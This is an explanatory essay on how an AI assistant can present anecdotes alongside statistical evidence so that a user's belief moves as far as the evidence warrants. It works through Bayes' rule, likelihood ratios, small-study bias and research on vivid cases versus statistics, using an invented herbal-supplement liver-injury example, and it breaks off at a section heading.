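# How AI assistants should convey the weight of evidence when a vivid case is involved

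## Evidence, base rates and how far a belief should move

People often ask AI assistants about risks and causes, where the evidence may range from one person's account of an illness to a study of thirty patients to a register covering a whole country. Readers often give the personal account more weight than it warrants and the register less. An assistant has to present such evidence together in a few paragraphs, and its choice of words and numbers can affect what the user believes. The problem is how to choose them so that the user's belief moves about as far as the evidence justifies.

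In an invented example, the supplement case, a user has read a long, detailed story about someone who took a herbal supplement and then suffered liver failure, and asks the assistant whether the supplement is dangerous. Real stories like this are easy to find. LADbible's *Government warning over online supplements after woman left brain damaged* (2026), for example, describes a woman who suffered liver failure. The assistant might discuss the story or give a figure for how rarely supplements harm the liver. Every sentence in either answer could be accurate, yet the answer could still leave the user far too frightened or far too calm. To judge the answer, we first need to know how much the story should change the user's belief, if at all.

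The usual way of building an assistant does not guarantee that it will get this right. Developers first train a language model to predict the next words in a very large body of text. Then, in the method that *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes as dominant, people rank alternative answers, a second model learns to predict their rankings, and further training makes the language model more likely to give answers that the second model scores highly. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) notes that the rankings can also come from other AI systems, and *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports that developers now often add training examples that they generate from written specifications.

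### Base rates, priors and likelihood ratios

A *base rate* is how common something is in the relevant group before one knows anything about the particular case. Here the group is everyone who takes the supplement, and the base rate is the share of them whose livers it injures. The user can't tell from the story how many people take the supplement or how many it has injured. For real products the group can be large. *Estimated Exposure to 6 Potentially Hepatotoxic Botanicals in US Adults* (Likhitsup, Chen and Fontana, 2024) analysed survey data from 9,685 people and found that 4.7% of US adults reported taking at least one of six plant products that may harm the liver, most often turmeric.

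The injuries are harder to count. Marginean (2025), in *Hepatotoxicity of Herbal and Dietary Supplements*, calls their true incidence unknown and probably underreported. The review *Liver diseases* cites a Delaware study that found 2.7 cases of drug-induced liver injury per 100,000 adults a year, nearly 43% of them from herbal and dietary supplements. Marginean reports that over half of American adults take such supplements. Together, these figures imply roughly 2 recognised injuries a year per 100,000 supplement users. This average covers products that probably differ a great deal, and it excludes injuries that doctors don't recognise.

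The size of the group also affects how many stories it produces. Bar-Hillel (1977), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments*, recalls a children's riddle: white sheep eat more grass than black sheep because there are more of them. In the same way, a popular supplement will lead to more stories of liver failure than an obscure one with the same risk.

A *prior belief* is how probable a person thinks a claim is before seeing new evidence. It can rest on a base rate, but the two are different. Mandel (2014) illustrates this in *The psychology of Bayesian reasoning* with the example of a forty-year-old woman who goes for routine breast screening. The base rate of cancer in her group is 1%, but if she has several characteristics that raise the risk, her prior should be higher than 1%, because it should take in everything she knows before the test.

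A *vivid case* is a concrete, detailed or emotionally striking report about one person or event. Freling et al. (2014) contrast an anecdote, which describes one specific instance, with a statistic, which summarises a series of instances.

The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. The strength of the evidence depends only on this ratio. *Introduction to Bayes rule odds form* gives the example of a medical test that comes out positive for 90% of sick people and 30% of healthy ones. A positive result is as strong as one from a test with rates of 60% and 20%, because in both tests a sick person is three times as likely as a healthy one to test positive. Evidence with a ratio of 1 has no bearing on the claim.

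### Bayes' rule applied to the supplement case

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which evidence should change a belief. It is simplest in terms of odds, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) defines as the probability of a claim divided by the probability of its negation. A belief of 5% corresponds to odds of 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. The rule is then a single multiplication:

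**new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio**

To get back to a probability, divide the odds by one plus the odds.

Let H be the claim that the supplement injures 1 in 1,000 people who take it. To keep the arithmetic short, assume the only alternative is that it injures 1 in 100,000, which is of the same order as the rough average for supplements given above. Both are claims about a base rate. The user initially gives H a 5% probability. Suppose a researcher picks one person at random from everyone who takes the supplement and finds that it has injured that person's liver. The calculation is as follows.

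- Old odds: 0.05 / 0.95 = 1/19, or about 0.053.
- Likelihood ratio: (1/1,000) / (1/100,000) = 100.
- New odds: 100 × 1/19, or about 5.26.
- New probability: 5.26 / 6.26, or about 84%.

A single case can therefore raise a belief from 5% to 84%, which may surprise people who have learned to dismiss anecdotes. The increase is this large because the injury is so rare under the alternative. If the supplement harms only 1 user in 100,000, a single user drawn at random is very unlikely to be one of those harmed.

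The 84% is the probability that the supplement belongs to the more dangerous kind, not the user's own chance of injury, which remains small. Averaging the two injury rates, weighted by how probable each kind now is, gives a risk of about 1 in 1,200, up from about 1 in 17,000 before the draw. An assistant that reported only the 84% would alarm people, while reporting only the 1 in 1,200 might hide how much had changed.

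The final belief also depends on the starting belief. With the same likelihood ratio of 100, a user who started at 1% should finish at about 50%, and one who started at 0.1% at about 9%. All of them have responded correctly, so *over-updating* has to be defined by the change in belief. It means moving a belief further than the likelihood ratio of the evidence warrants, and *under-updating* means moving it less far than the ratio warrants. A user who went from 5% to 99% after the random draw would be treating the evidence as if its ratio were about 1,900, and one who went from 5% to only 10% as if it were about 2.

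Scholars disagree about whether the starting point, or prior, belongs in an account of evidence. Many Bayesians hold that a rational person's confidence should be proportionate to their total evidence. The biostatistician Richard Royall, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, objects that priors are generally unknown or personal, and holds that likelihood ratios alone measure what scientific evidence supports. This disagreement matters less for an assistant than it might seem, because both camps give the likelihood ratio a central place. An assistant seldom knows the user's prior, but in a case with two definite rates the likelihood ratio is the same for every user.

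### What the 84% depends on

The calculation assumes that the case was drawn at random from everyone who takes the supplement. That is rarely true of a published story, because cases without liver damage are rarely written up. A widely used supplement will injure somebody at either rate, so a story of liver failure may be nearly as likely to appear if the supplement is fairly safe as if it is not, especially if someone went looking for one. The likelihood ratio of the story the user read could therefore be far below 100, and perhaps close to 1. Koehler (1996), in *The base rate fallacy reconsidered*, objected to mechanical uses of Bayes' theorem that leave its key assumptions unchecked, and concluding 84% from a magazine story would be a good example.

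Even with a true random draw, we have to know that the supplement caused the injury, which can be hard to establish. *The contemporary epidemiology, causes, and management of drug-induced liver injury* attributes much of the uncertainty about the condition's incidence to doctors' difficulty in diagnosing it. Suppose that other causes injure the livers of 1 user in 10,000 over the same period, and that nobody can tell those injuries apart from the supplement's. The probability that a randomly drawn user has a liver injury is then 11 in 10,000 if H is true and 11 in 100,000 if it is false. The likelihood ratio drops from 100 to 10, so belief in H should rise from 5% to about 34%.

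The report might also be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Richard Jeffrey's rule, which averages the beliefs one would hold if the report were true and if it were false, weighted by the probability of each. A user who is 80% sure of the report in the original random-draw case should end at 0.8 × 84% + 0.2 × 5%, or about 68%. People seem to find this discounting unnatural. Richards Heuer (1999) observes in *Biases in Evaluation of Evidence*, a chapter of a book for CIA analysts, that analysts tend to either accept doubtful information wholly or drop it altogether.

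### Vividness and errors in both directions

The rule uses only the old odds and how probable the evidence is under each claim. It has no term for vividness, which is how concretely or movingly someone tells the story. If a clerk reduced the user's story to one line in a hospital register, keeping every fact that bears on the cause and on how the case came to light, that line would support H exactly as much as the story did.

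Details matter only if they change the likelihood ratio. A statement that doctors had ruled out viral hepatitis and other medicines would remove rival causes and, in the example above, raise the ratio from 10 back towards 100. A description of the family at the bedside would not change it. But both kinds of detail make a story more gripping, and a reader may not distinguish between them.

Heuer writes that the impact of information on the mind is only imperfectly related to its value as evidence. His example is a car buyer who overhears a stranger complaining about a faulty Volvo. Logically, the complaint adds one car to the sample behind the published repair statistics, so it should hardly change the buyer's opinion. Heuer advises analysts to give anecdotes little weight unless they are known to be typical, and perhaps none if better aggregate data are available. This is a reasonable rule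 of thumb, but it does not hold for every case. Good and bad makes both produce some faulty cars, so one faulty car has a likelihood ratio not far from 1, whereas one injured user, drawn at random, had a ratio of 100.

Vividness does not explain every failure to use base rates. Bar-Hillel opens with a problem that has little vivid detail. A city has 85% blue cabs and 15% green ones. A cab is involved in a hit-and-run at night, and a witness, who identifies either colour correctly 80% of the time, calls it green. The prior odds for green are 15 to 85, the likelihood ratio is 80/20 = 4, and the new odds are 12 to 17, which makes a probability of 41%. In three studies with 147 subjects in total, the median answer was 80%, which is the witness's accuracy with no adjustment for the base rate. Bar-Hillel argued that people ignore base rates when they judge them irrelevant, and that the cab problem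 shows the effect to be more general than other psychologists had suggested when they attributed it to the contrast between pallid, abstract figures and a vivid case. If that is right, an assistant that only removes the vivid details from a story may still leave its user ignoring the base rate.

Researchers disagree about how general base-rate neglect is. Koehler concluded from a review of the experiments that people almost always use base rates to some degree, and use them more when they have learned them from experience or can picture them as frequencies. People can also move their beliefs too little in response to evidence, which psychologists call conservatism. In an experiment Mandel reports, subjects saw twenty patients one after another and then judged how probable an illness was. They overestimated low probabilities and underestimated high ones. If an assistant assumed that stories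 sway every user too much and pushed them all back towards the base rate, it would worsen the judgments of those who had already moved too little.

A vivid case can also be reassuring. Suppose the user's sister has taken the supplement for years and feels well, and treat her too as a random draw. Her chance of avoiding harm is 99.9% if H is true and 99.999% if it is false. The likelihood ratio is about 0.999, so belief in H should fall from 5% to 4.995%. Her good health is almost no evidence about an injury this rare, however warmly she recommends the supplement. It would take about 4,650 unharmed users, all drawn at random, to cancel out one injured user.

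## What the number of cases adds: small studies and large ones

One unharmed user provides almost no evidence, but the evidence from many users adds up. Most of the data an assistant can present alongside a story, such as trials, surveys and registers, consists of many such observations.

The *evidential weight* of such data is how far it should move a belief. This depends on the data's *direction*, meaning how far the observations point one way, the *amount of evidence*, meaning how many observations there are, and how the data was obtained. Suppose the supplement is sold as a sleep aid. In one report, 8 of 10 users slept better, and in another, 800 of 1,000 did. The direction is the same in both, but the second report has 100 times as many observations.

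### Two meanings of "weight"

Different authors use the word "weight" for different things. In *The Weight of Arguments*, a chapter from 1921, the economist John Maynard Keynes distinguished the probability of a conclusion, which depends on the balance of favourable and unfavourable evidence, from the weight of the argument, which depends on the balance of relevant knowledge and relevant ignorance. New evidence can lower the probability, but it always adds weight in Keynes's sense. Keynes was unsure how important the idea was, and thought that people could compare weights only in a restricted class of cases.

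The statistician I. J. Good used the term for the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. Good, in *Weight of Evidence*, called the topic almost as important as probability itself. Good took up the idea from Alan Turing, who used it in wartime codebreaking and measured it in *decibans*:

**weight of evidence in decibans = 10 × log₁₀(likelihood ratio)**

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition, so we can sum the contributions of independent observations. H is the claim that the supplement injures 1 user in 1,000 rather than 1 in 100,000. The injured user drawn at random, with a likelihood ratio of 100, contributes 20 decibans in favour of H. Each unharmed user contributes about −0.0043 decibans, so it takes about 4,650 unharmed users to cancel out the injured one (20 ÷ 0.0043).

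Evidence can have a great deal of weight in one of these senses and none in the other. Suppose a coin favours either heads or tails, by the same margin in either case, and 1,000 spins produce 500 of each. The spins have zero weight in Good's sense, since they don't favour either claim, but they add a great deal of weight in Keynes's sense. Good's measure already takes the number of observations into account, so an assistant that has correctly worked out a small study's likelihood ratio should not discount the study again for being small.

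### Eight in ten and 800 in 1,000

A *95% interval* shows how precisely a study estimates a rate. One way to calculate it is to start from a uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally probable, and apply Bayes' rule. After 8 successes in 10, the true rate has a 95% probability of lying between about 48% and 94%. After 800 in 1,000, the interval is about 77% to 82%. The width is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of people, so a study with a hundred times as many people has an interval about a tenth as wide.

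A study of ten people can still answer some questions fairly well, so whether a study is too small depends on what the person asking wants to know. With the same prior, 8 successes in 10 give a probability of about 97% that more than half of all users sleep better, but only about 69% that more than 70% do. With 800 successes in 1,000, it is practically certain that more than 70% do.

The more evidence there already is, the less the next observations should change the estimate, which is one reason to care about weight in Keynes's sense. With a uniform prior, the best estimate of the rate is the number of successes plus one, divided by the number of people plus two. That is 75% for the small report and 79.9% for the large one. If two more users then say that the supplement did nothing for them, the estimates fall to 64% and 79.8%. A user who has heard only "80% slept better" can't tell whether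 the figure comes from a small report or a large one.

### When a study finds no harm

Safety studies often find no cases of the harm in question, but the risk may still be above zero. By the *rule of three*, if none of n people suffers the harm, the 95% upper bound on its rate is about 3/n. If the true rate is p, the probability that n independent people all escape the harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. If the rate were any higher, the study would have had more than a 95% chance of finding at least one case.

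A trial of 300 people with no liver injuries therefore excludes only rates above about 1 in 100, ten times the rate under H. Even if H is true, such a trial has a 74% chance of finding no injuries, so a user who gave H a 5% probability before the trial should lower it only to about 3.8%. If a trial of 3,000 people finds no injuries, the upper bound is about 1 in 1,000 and the user's probability for H should fall to about 0.3%. Lowering the bound to 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 people with no injuries.

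The rule also assumes that the researchers would have noticed an injury. If they relied on self-reports and did no blood tests, "no injuries" may mean only that nobody reported symptoms.

### How people respond to direction and amount

Amos Tversky and Dale Griffin tested whether people's confidence follows the amount of evidence as well as its direction. They published the work in 1992. *Decision Under Conflict* (Tversky, 1990), a report to the US Air Force's research office, includes an earlier draft. In the draft's main experiment, 16 Stanford students imagined spinning a coin. A spun coin, unlike a tossed one, tends to favour one side. The students knew that this coin landed on its favoured side three times in five, but not which side that was. They saw 12 sets of results, each with 3 to 33 spins and more heads than tails, and judged the probability that the coin favoured heads. The student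 whose answers came closest to the correct values would win $20.

Each head is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times as probable if the coin favours heads as if it favours tails, and each tail reverses that ratio. Since the two possibilities start out equally probable, the correct odds are 1.5 raised to the number of heads minus the number of tails. Five heads and no tails are therefore exactly as strong as 19 heads and 14 tails. The students' answers were very different:

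| Heads | Tails | Correct probability | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 77% | 85% |
| 10 | 7 | 77% | 59.5% |
| 5 | 0 | 88% | 92.5% |
| 11 | 6 | 88% | 64.5% |
| 19 | 14 | 88% | 60% |

Griffin and Tversky then estimated how much the answers depended on the proportion of heads, which they called "strength", and on the number of spins, which they called "weight". The two coefficients would be equal if the answers were correct, but for the students they were 1.0 and 0.17, a ratio of nearly six to one. Sixteen students is a small sample, and the published paper reported a ratio of nearly three to one. Both results erred in the same direction, with too much confidence after a few spins that all agreed and too little after many spins with a modest majority.

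In the coin problem, few people would guess that 19–14 is as informative as 5–0, and some of the error may come from the unfamiliar arithmetic. But in another experiment in the draft, people also got an easier case wrong. Forty students learned the initial probability that a coin favoured heads, then saw ten spins. Five heads and five tails are no evidence either way, so a student who began at 90% should have stayed there. The median answer was 60%. When the initial probability was 10%, the median answer was 22.5%. The students treated an even split as a reason to move towards 50%.

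A further experiment, with 50 students, varied the alternative to a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. In one version the alternative was a 50% coin, and in the other it was a 25% coin. Seven heads in 12 spins make the 60% coin 54% probable in the first version and 95% probable in the second, but the students' median answers were 55% and 65%. They seem to have asked how well the results fitted the 60% coin and paid little attention to how badly they fitted the other one. Someone who reads about a liver failure may similarly notice that the story fits a dangerous supplement without asking how often such stories would appear if the supplement were fairly safe.

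Tversky (1992), in *Decision Under Conflict*, the final report on the same project, extended the idea beyond the number of cases. When people read a letter of recommendation, they attend more to how warm it is than to how credible its writer is. This account predicts that people will put too much confidence in a gripping story from an unreliable source and too little in a dull finding from a huge register.

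People do take some account of the amount of evidence. The 1990 draft cites an experiment by Ziva Kunda and Richard Nisbett, who told subjects that one schoolboy had beaten another on either one spelling test or twenty, and asked who would do better later. Most subjects (69%) correctly expected the record of twenty tests to be the better guide. In *The strength and weight of evidence in choice and confidence*, Kvam and Pleskac used two simple perceptual tasks and varied the proportion and the sample size separately. Judging by response times, people gave the two equal credence when making choices, though the experiments also found that people overemphasized the proportion, or strength. People usually seem to know that more data is better but don't adjust their confidence enough for it.

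### The law of small numbers

By the law of large numbers, the average of a large random sample will very probably be close to the population average. In 1971 Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave the name "law of small numbers" to the mistaken belief that small samples resemble the population just as closely.

They found this belief among professional psychologists. They asked the psychologists to imagine an experiment on 20 subjects with a *statistically significant* result, meaning one so far from zero that chance alone would produce a result at least as extreme less than 5% of the time. The result was 2.23 standard errors from zero, where a standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. They then asked how likely it was that ten more subjects would give a significant result on their own, by a somewhat easier test that counts only results in the predicted direction.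 The median answer was 85%.

The right answer is slightly under one half. If the effect is exactly as large as the first experiment found, the expected result with half as many subjects is 2.23/√2, or about 1.58 standard errors, just short of the 1.645 that the easier test requires. Even that assumption is generous, because the first experiment may have overestimated the effect.

In 1972, Kahneman and Tversky described two hospitals, one with about 45 births a day and one with about 15, and asked people which would record more days in a year on which over 60% of the babies were boys. Most people missed the correct answer, the smaller hospital. If boys and girls are equally likely, it will have about 55 such days and the larger about 25, because small samples produce extreme proportions more often. For the same reason, a list of supplements ranked by recorded injury rate will tend to have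 products with few users at both the top and the bottom.

### Why small published studies exaggerate

Chance errors alone would make small studies unreliable, but their estimates would be too low about as often as too high. The estimates are exaggerated on average when journals, researchers or readers pay attention only to significant results.

Suppose the supplement does improve sleep, by 0.2 standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how much sleep quality varies from person to person, so this is a small effect. Researchers give the supplement to 20 people and a placebo to another 20. In standard deviations, the standard error of the difference between the groups is √(1/20 + 1/20), or about 0.32. To be significant, an estimate has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, which is about 0.62. Even a correct estimate of 0.2 would therefore not be significant, and any significant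 estimate would be at least three times the size of the true effect.

Only about 10% of such studies would reach significance. The estimates in those significant studies would average about 0.77 in size, nearly four times the true effect, and in about 1 in 20 of them the supplement would appear to make sleep worse. With 800 people in each group, the standard error would be 0.05 and the threshold for significance about 0.1. About 98% of studies would then be significant, and their estimates would average very close to 0.2.

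A significant result is only weak evidence of an effect in the smaller study. Suppose the true effect is either 0.2 or zero. A study with 20 people per group has about a 10% chance of a significant result if the effect is 0.2 and a 5% chance if it is zero, so a significant result has a likelihood ratio of only about 2. With 800 people per group, the ratio is about 20. Both abstracts could include the same sentence, "the supplement significantly improved sleep".

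It can be tempting to think that a significant result from a small study is especially impressive, since the effect must have been large to show up. What had to be large was the estimate, and chance may have supplied most of it. One remedy is to pull the estimate towards what is usual for similar treatments. Suppose that the effects of sleep supplements vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.3. For roughly bell-shaped errors, Bayes' rule multiplies the estimate by

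**0.3² / (0.3² + standard error²)**

For the study with 20 people per group, this factor is about 0.47, so an estimate of 0.7 becomes about 0.33. For the study with 800 per group, it is about 0.97, and the estimate hardly changes. The figure of 0.3 is an assumption, and changing it would change the correction. But taking the 0.7 at face value also assumes something, that very large effects are as common as small ones.

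### What an assistant has to report about a study

An assistant that tells the user "a study found that it improves sleep" gives the direction of the effect but not its size. The user needs at least the number of people studied and the confidence interval. If the trial of 40 people had produced an estimate of 0.65 standard deviations, its 95% interval would run from about 0.03 to 1.27, or from almost no benefit to a very large one. When the question is about harm and the study found none, the upper bound from the rule of three shows how high the risk could still plausibly be.

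The interval can't replace a description of the design, because it covers only chance errors. If 800 of 1,000 users slept better but the study had no comparison group, the narrow interval of 77% to 82% estimates how many people improved, not how many improved because of the supplement. People tend to try a sleep aid when they are sleeping badly, and some would have recovered anyway. Adding 10,000 users would narrow the interval without removing this problem. Similarly, a study that followed 3,000 people for two weeks may provide little evidence about an injury that takes months to develop.

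The user should also know whether anyone has repeated the study, and how large the repeat was. "Later research failed to confirm the finding" can overstate the evidence against it if the repeat was small. If the true effect is 0.2, a repeat with 20 people per group will fail to reach significance about 90% of the time. With no effect, it would fail 95% of the time, so the failure has a likelihood ratio of about 0.95 and should hardly change anyone's mind. Ten such trials combined would have 200 people in each group and a standard error of 0.1, whether or not any of them was significant alone. An assistant that keeps track of these numbers, which current models may not do reliably, should give the user the combined estimate rather than a tally of successes and failures.

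## How strongly vivid cases move people

A user who learns that a trial of 3,000 people found no liver injuries may still think mostly about one person whose liver failed. Since the 1970s, many psychologists have held that people usually respond to particular cases and neglect statistics, and striking experiments support this claim. But later studies found many situations in which statistics persuade people at least as well as stories do, so an assistant needs to know when a story is likely to outweigh the statistics.

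### Descriptions that displace the base rate

Some of the best-known evidence comes from Kahneman and Tversky (1972), in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, an early version of their 1973 article. They told 85 people that psychologists had written short descriptions of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. They told another 86 that there were 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Everyone read the same five descriptions, supposedly drawn at random from the 100, and judged how likely each man was to be an engineer. One description was of Jack, a careful man of 45 who enjoyed carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles.

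Jack's description has the same likelihood ratio for both groups, so the ratio cancels when we compare them, even though nobody knows its value. By Bayes' rule, the second group's odds should be about 5.4 times the first group's, since (70/30) / (30/70) ≈ 5.4. If the description leads the first group to 50%, it should lead the second to about 84%, but the average judgments were 50% and 55%.

The subjects did know how to use a base rate. When asked about a man drawn at random, with no description, the two groups correctly answered 30% and 70%. They also read about Dick, a married man of 30 with no children, who was able, motivated and well liked by his colleagues. Kahneman and Tversky wrote this description to have no bearing on Dick's profession, so the answers should have stayed at 30% and 70%. Instead, the median answer in both groups was 50%, which shows that an uninformative description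 was enough to make people drop a base rate they had used correctly without it.

Warning people that the evidence is poor can make them less confident without changing their judgment. In another experiment in the same paper, subjects read sketches of five ninth-grade boys and ranked nine fields of graduate study by how likely each boy was to have ended up in them. The researchers told one group that students like them got such predictions right about 55% of the time, and told another group that the figure was 27%. Average confidence in the first choice was 70% in the first group and 56% in the second. The warning should also have moved the second group's rankings towards the fields with the most students, but it did not. Similarly, if an assistant adds "this is only weak evidence" to a story, the user might reach the same conclusion with less confidence.

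People can also keep believing a description after learning facts that count against it. Kahneman and Tversky gave 114 psychology graduate students a sketch of Tom W., an orderly student with little sympathy for other people. The sketch came from projective tests, in which psychologists interpret a person's responses to ambiguous material. The students thought predictions from such tests would be right only 23% of the time, but more than 95% of them still thought Tom was more likely to study computer science than humanities or education, a field that another group estimated to be about three times as large. The researchers then revealed that Tom was training to teach handicapped children, and only 24% of the students mentioned that the sketch might be inaccurate.

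These experiments are good evidence that people neglect base rates, but they don't show how vividness affects people, because Dick's description is very dull. The subjects were also reasoning from a group to one person, whereas the user in the supplement case has to reason from one person to everyone who takes the supplement.

### Generalising from one person

Ruth Hamill, Timothy Wilson and Richard Nisbett tested that kind of inference in 1980 with a story about a woman on welfare. According to *Biased sampling*, they told some readers that she was typical of people on welfare, others that she was atypical, and a third group nothing about this. Macmillan's *The Persuasive Power of Anecdotes* reports that the story made attitudes to welfare less positive whether readers had heard that she was typical or atypical. In a second experiment, people watched an interview with a prison guard who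 seemed either humane or brutal. Their opinions of prison guards in general shifted towards the one they had seen, and whether he was typical again made little difference.

If people disregard the label "atypical", then an assistant that retells the liver-failure story and adds that such cases are rare may offset the story's effect less than it appears to. But people may not have disregarded the label. They could accept that the woman on welfare was unusual and still resent the system that had supported her, because an attitude to welfare is not an estimate of how many recipients resemble her. Research on single cases in news reports is closer to our question. The clearest effects there are on people's estimates of how common something is, but these effects look less robust once the analysis allows for several measurements coming from the same study.

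Nisbett later emphasised that people can reason statistically. In *The Use of Statistical Heuristics in Everyday Inductive Reasoning*, Nisbett, Krantz and colleagues (1983) point out that someone with nine grandchildren, all boys, may sensibly wonder why, but wondering the same about three would sound odd, because everyone can see that three boys may be due to chance. People also don't think a student is brilliant for getting an A+ on an exam in which nobody scored below A−. The researchers conclude that people are more likely to reason statistically when they can see how a sample came about and what part chance played.

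Both are hard to see in a story of liver failure, which shows only one patient and usually gives a reason for everything that happens. On this account, the user struggles partly because the story hides the statistical problem, and an assistant could help by saying how many people take the supplement.

### Whether vividness itself has an effect

Nisbett and Lee Ross proposed that vivid information has more influence because it is emotionally interesting, concrete and close to the reader, and so holds attention and comes easily to mind. To test this, researchers have to keep a message's content the same and change only how it is told. Comparing a patient's story with a table of injury rates would not test it, because the two contain different evidence.

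Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the laboratory experiments in 1982 and concluded that the effect of vividness is "weak if existent at all" (quoted in Blondé and Girandola, 2016, *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness*). In 1988, Rebecca Collins, Taylor and colleagues offered an explanation of why so many people believe in the effect anyway. In two experiments, people rated vivid messages as more persuasive than dull ones, but they did not change people's attitudes any more.

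Vivid details can make a message less persuasive. Kurt Frey and Alice Eagly found that people who heard a vivid recording of an editorial agreed with it less than people who heard an abstract version. They suggested that the vivid details had distracted listeners from the argument. Kisielius and Sternthal argued in *Detecting and explaining vividness effects in attitudinal judgments* (1984) that the effect depends on whether the information that comes to mind favours the message.

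Blondé and Girandola combined 43 experiments with 7,575 participants and found that vivid messages moved attitudes by 0.31 standard deviations more than dull ones (95% interval 0.18 to 0.43), and intentions to act by 0.39. An effect of 0.31 means the average person in the vivid group was more favourable to the message than about 62% of the other group, where 50% would mean no effect. Without the outlying studies, the estimates fell to 0.17 for attitudes and 0.22 for intentions.

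The true effect may be smaller still, because Blondé and Girandola left out studies that reported a non-significant result without giving the averages. They also found that the studies were lopsided in the way one would expect if small studies with weak results had gone unpublished. They judged this bias unlikely because a statistical test for it was not significant, with p-values of 0.07 and 0.09. That conclusion seems too confident, since a test on a few dozen studies can easily miss a real bias.

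The experiments also varied a great deal. Changing abstract wording to concrete wording had relatively little effect on intentions. Adding a personal testimony had more, although only five studies tested this. The effect of vividness was also larger where people remembered more of the message. Its effect on attitudes was larger for positive topics, such as products for sale, than for negative ones, such as health risks, which would be surprising if vividness worked mainly through fear.

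These experiments measured whether people came to agree with a message, but not how far they should have, so they don't show whether vivid messages lead to over-updating. For example, the injured user drawn at random justified a rise from 5% to about 34% when other causes could also have injured the liver. If a dry report moved readers to 15% and a gripping one moved them to 25%, the gripping report would be more persuasive and leave them with a more accurate belief.

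### Stories compared with statistics

Other studies compare messages that rely on a story with messages that rely on statistics. On average, the stories have not been much more persuasive, as they should be if people generally neglected statistics. Allen et al. (1997) combined 15 investigations and found statistics slightly more persuasive, with a correlation of 0.10. In *A Meta-Analysis Comparing the Effectiveness of Narrative vs. Statistical Evidence*, Xu (2022) combined 65 comparisons with 13,113 participants and found essentially no difference, with a correlation of 0.016 in favour of stories (95% interval from −0.014 to 0.045).

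Large effects in opposite directions can average out to near zero, and the results seem to depend partly on what researchers measure. *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence* (2014) analysed three outcomes separately and found that statistics had more influence on beliefs and attitudes, while stories had more influence on what people intended to do. This is fairly encouraging for an assistant trying to correct a belief with figures, but changing the user's belief about the risk may not change whether they stop taking the supplement.

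Results for beliefs about risk are less encouraging. Choi, Chen and Guo (2025) found in *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion* that stories increased both people's perception of environmental risks and their intention to act. Perceived risk is a kind of belief, but researchers often measure it by asking how worried or threatened people feel, so it may behave more like an intention than an estimate of a rate.

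Freling, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts*, found across 61 papers that anecdotes had more influence than statistics when people were emotionally engaged, as with a severe threat, a health issue or something that affected them personally. Statistics had more influence when the threat was mild, the topic was not health, or the issue affected other people. Booth (2020), in the university's press release, *UTA study*, overstated this finding by claiming that people "tune out facts" in medical emergencies, since statistics can influence people less than an anecdote does and still influence them a good deal.

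Freling and colleagues' result also doesn't fit well with Xu's. Even within health communication, Xu found no overall difference between stories and statistics, and stories had an advantage only in messages that urged people to take preventive measures. So a question being about health is probably too crude a sign that a user will give a story too much weight. Whether the user feels threatened may be a better sign, but a meta-analysis can't easily settle this, because studies of severe threats differ from studies of mild ones in many other ways.

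In *Involved but Inaccurate*, Freling, Saini and Yang asked 293 people to choose car insurance for a long trip abroad. Customer satisfaction ratings favoured one policy and a colleague's experience favoured the other. The researchers made the decision more important to some participants in a way that made them feel vulnerable, and to others in a way that did not. When the decision mattered more, participants relied less on the colleague's story if they did not feel vulnerable, and more on it if they did. Yet a person's chance of needing the insurance does not affect which policy is better.

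A second experiment suggested that emotional engagement was the reason. Two more found a stronger effect in people who tend to think about things in their context than in people who analyse them piece by piece. If emotional engagement also explains the effect outside insurance, urging a frightened user to take the question seriously would be a poor remedy, because the user already does and the fear is part of what draws them to the story.

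### An anecdote that the statistics already include

Most of these experiments have no correct answer to compare people's answers with. *The impact of anecdotal information on medical decision-making* (Jaramillo, Horne and Goldwater, 2019) describes one that does. Participants read about a clinical trial in which vitamin B-12 injections worked for 87.3% of 1,000 people with chronic headaches. Some also read about Jamie, a patient in that trial whose headaches persisted but who had no side effects.

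Anyone who knows the trial's result already knows that the injections failed for about 127 people. Learning that Jamie was one of them has a likelihood ratio of 1, so Jamie's story should not change anyone's belief in the treatment. But in the first experiment, with 431 participants, people who read the story rated the injections as clearly less effective than did people who saw only the statistics. They were also less willing to try the injections or give them to a child.

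A second experiment, again with 431 participants, tested two possible remedies. The researchers stated the failure rate of 12.7% outright, in case the story had only reminded people that treatments can fail. They also gave some participants a second story, about a patient for whom the injections had worked. Neither remedy removed the failure story's effect on how well people thought the treatment worked, and the group that read both stories rated it about as low as the group that read only the story of failure. Balancing one anecdote with another, an obvious approach for an assistant, did not work in this experiment.

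The third and largest experiment, with 1,539 participants, addressed the possibility that people hadn't realised Jamie was in the trial. Some participants saw a picture of 100 small figures coloured by outcome, with Jamie's figure circled. The picture raised ratings of the treatment, but the story lowered them as much with the picture as without it.

Jamie's story therefore produced over-updating in all three experiments, and these are the clearest such results in this literature. But the paper's conclusion that the story caused people to "ignore" the statistics does not follow. No group read about Jamie's failure without also seeing the trial's result, so we can't tell how low the ratings would have been if people had ignored that result. The third experiment suggests that people did not ignore the statistics, because a clearer picture of them helped those who had read the story just as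 much as those who hadn't.

Two other doubts remain. Participants answered on a five-point scale from "not effective at all" to "extremely effective", and no point on that scale is the single correct rating for a treatment that works for 87.3% of patients. Participants might also have taken the researchers' choice to describe a failure as a hint about the treatment. But the same inference can arise in real conversations, where a user may reasonably suppose that an assistant had a reason for bringing up one bad outcome.

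The effect may not extend to every subject. Jamie's case concerned medicine, but Jaramillo and colleagues cite work by Jos Hornikx in which anecdotes did not affect how people used statistical evidence about government policy. That difference would make sense if the effect depends on emotional engagement.

### Giving to one person and believing that there are many

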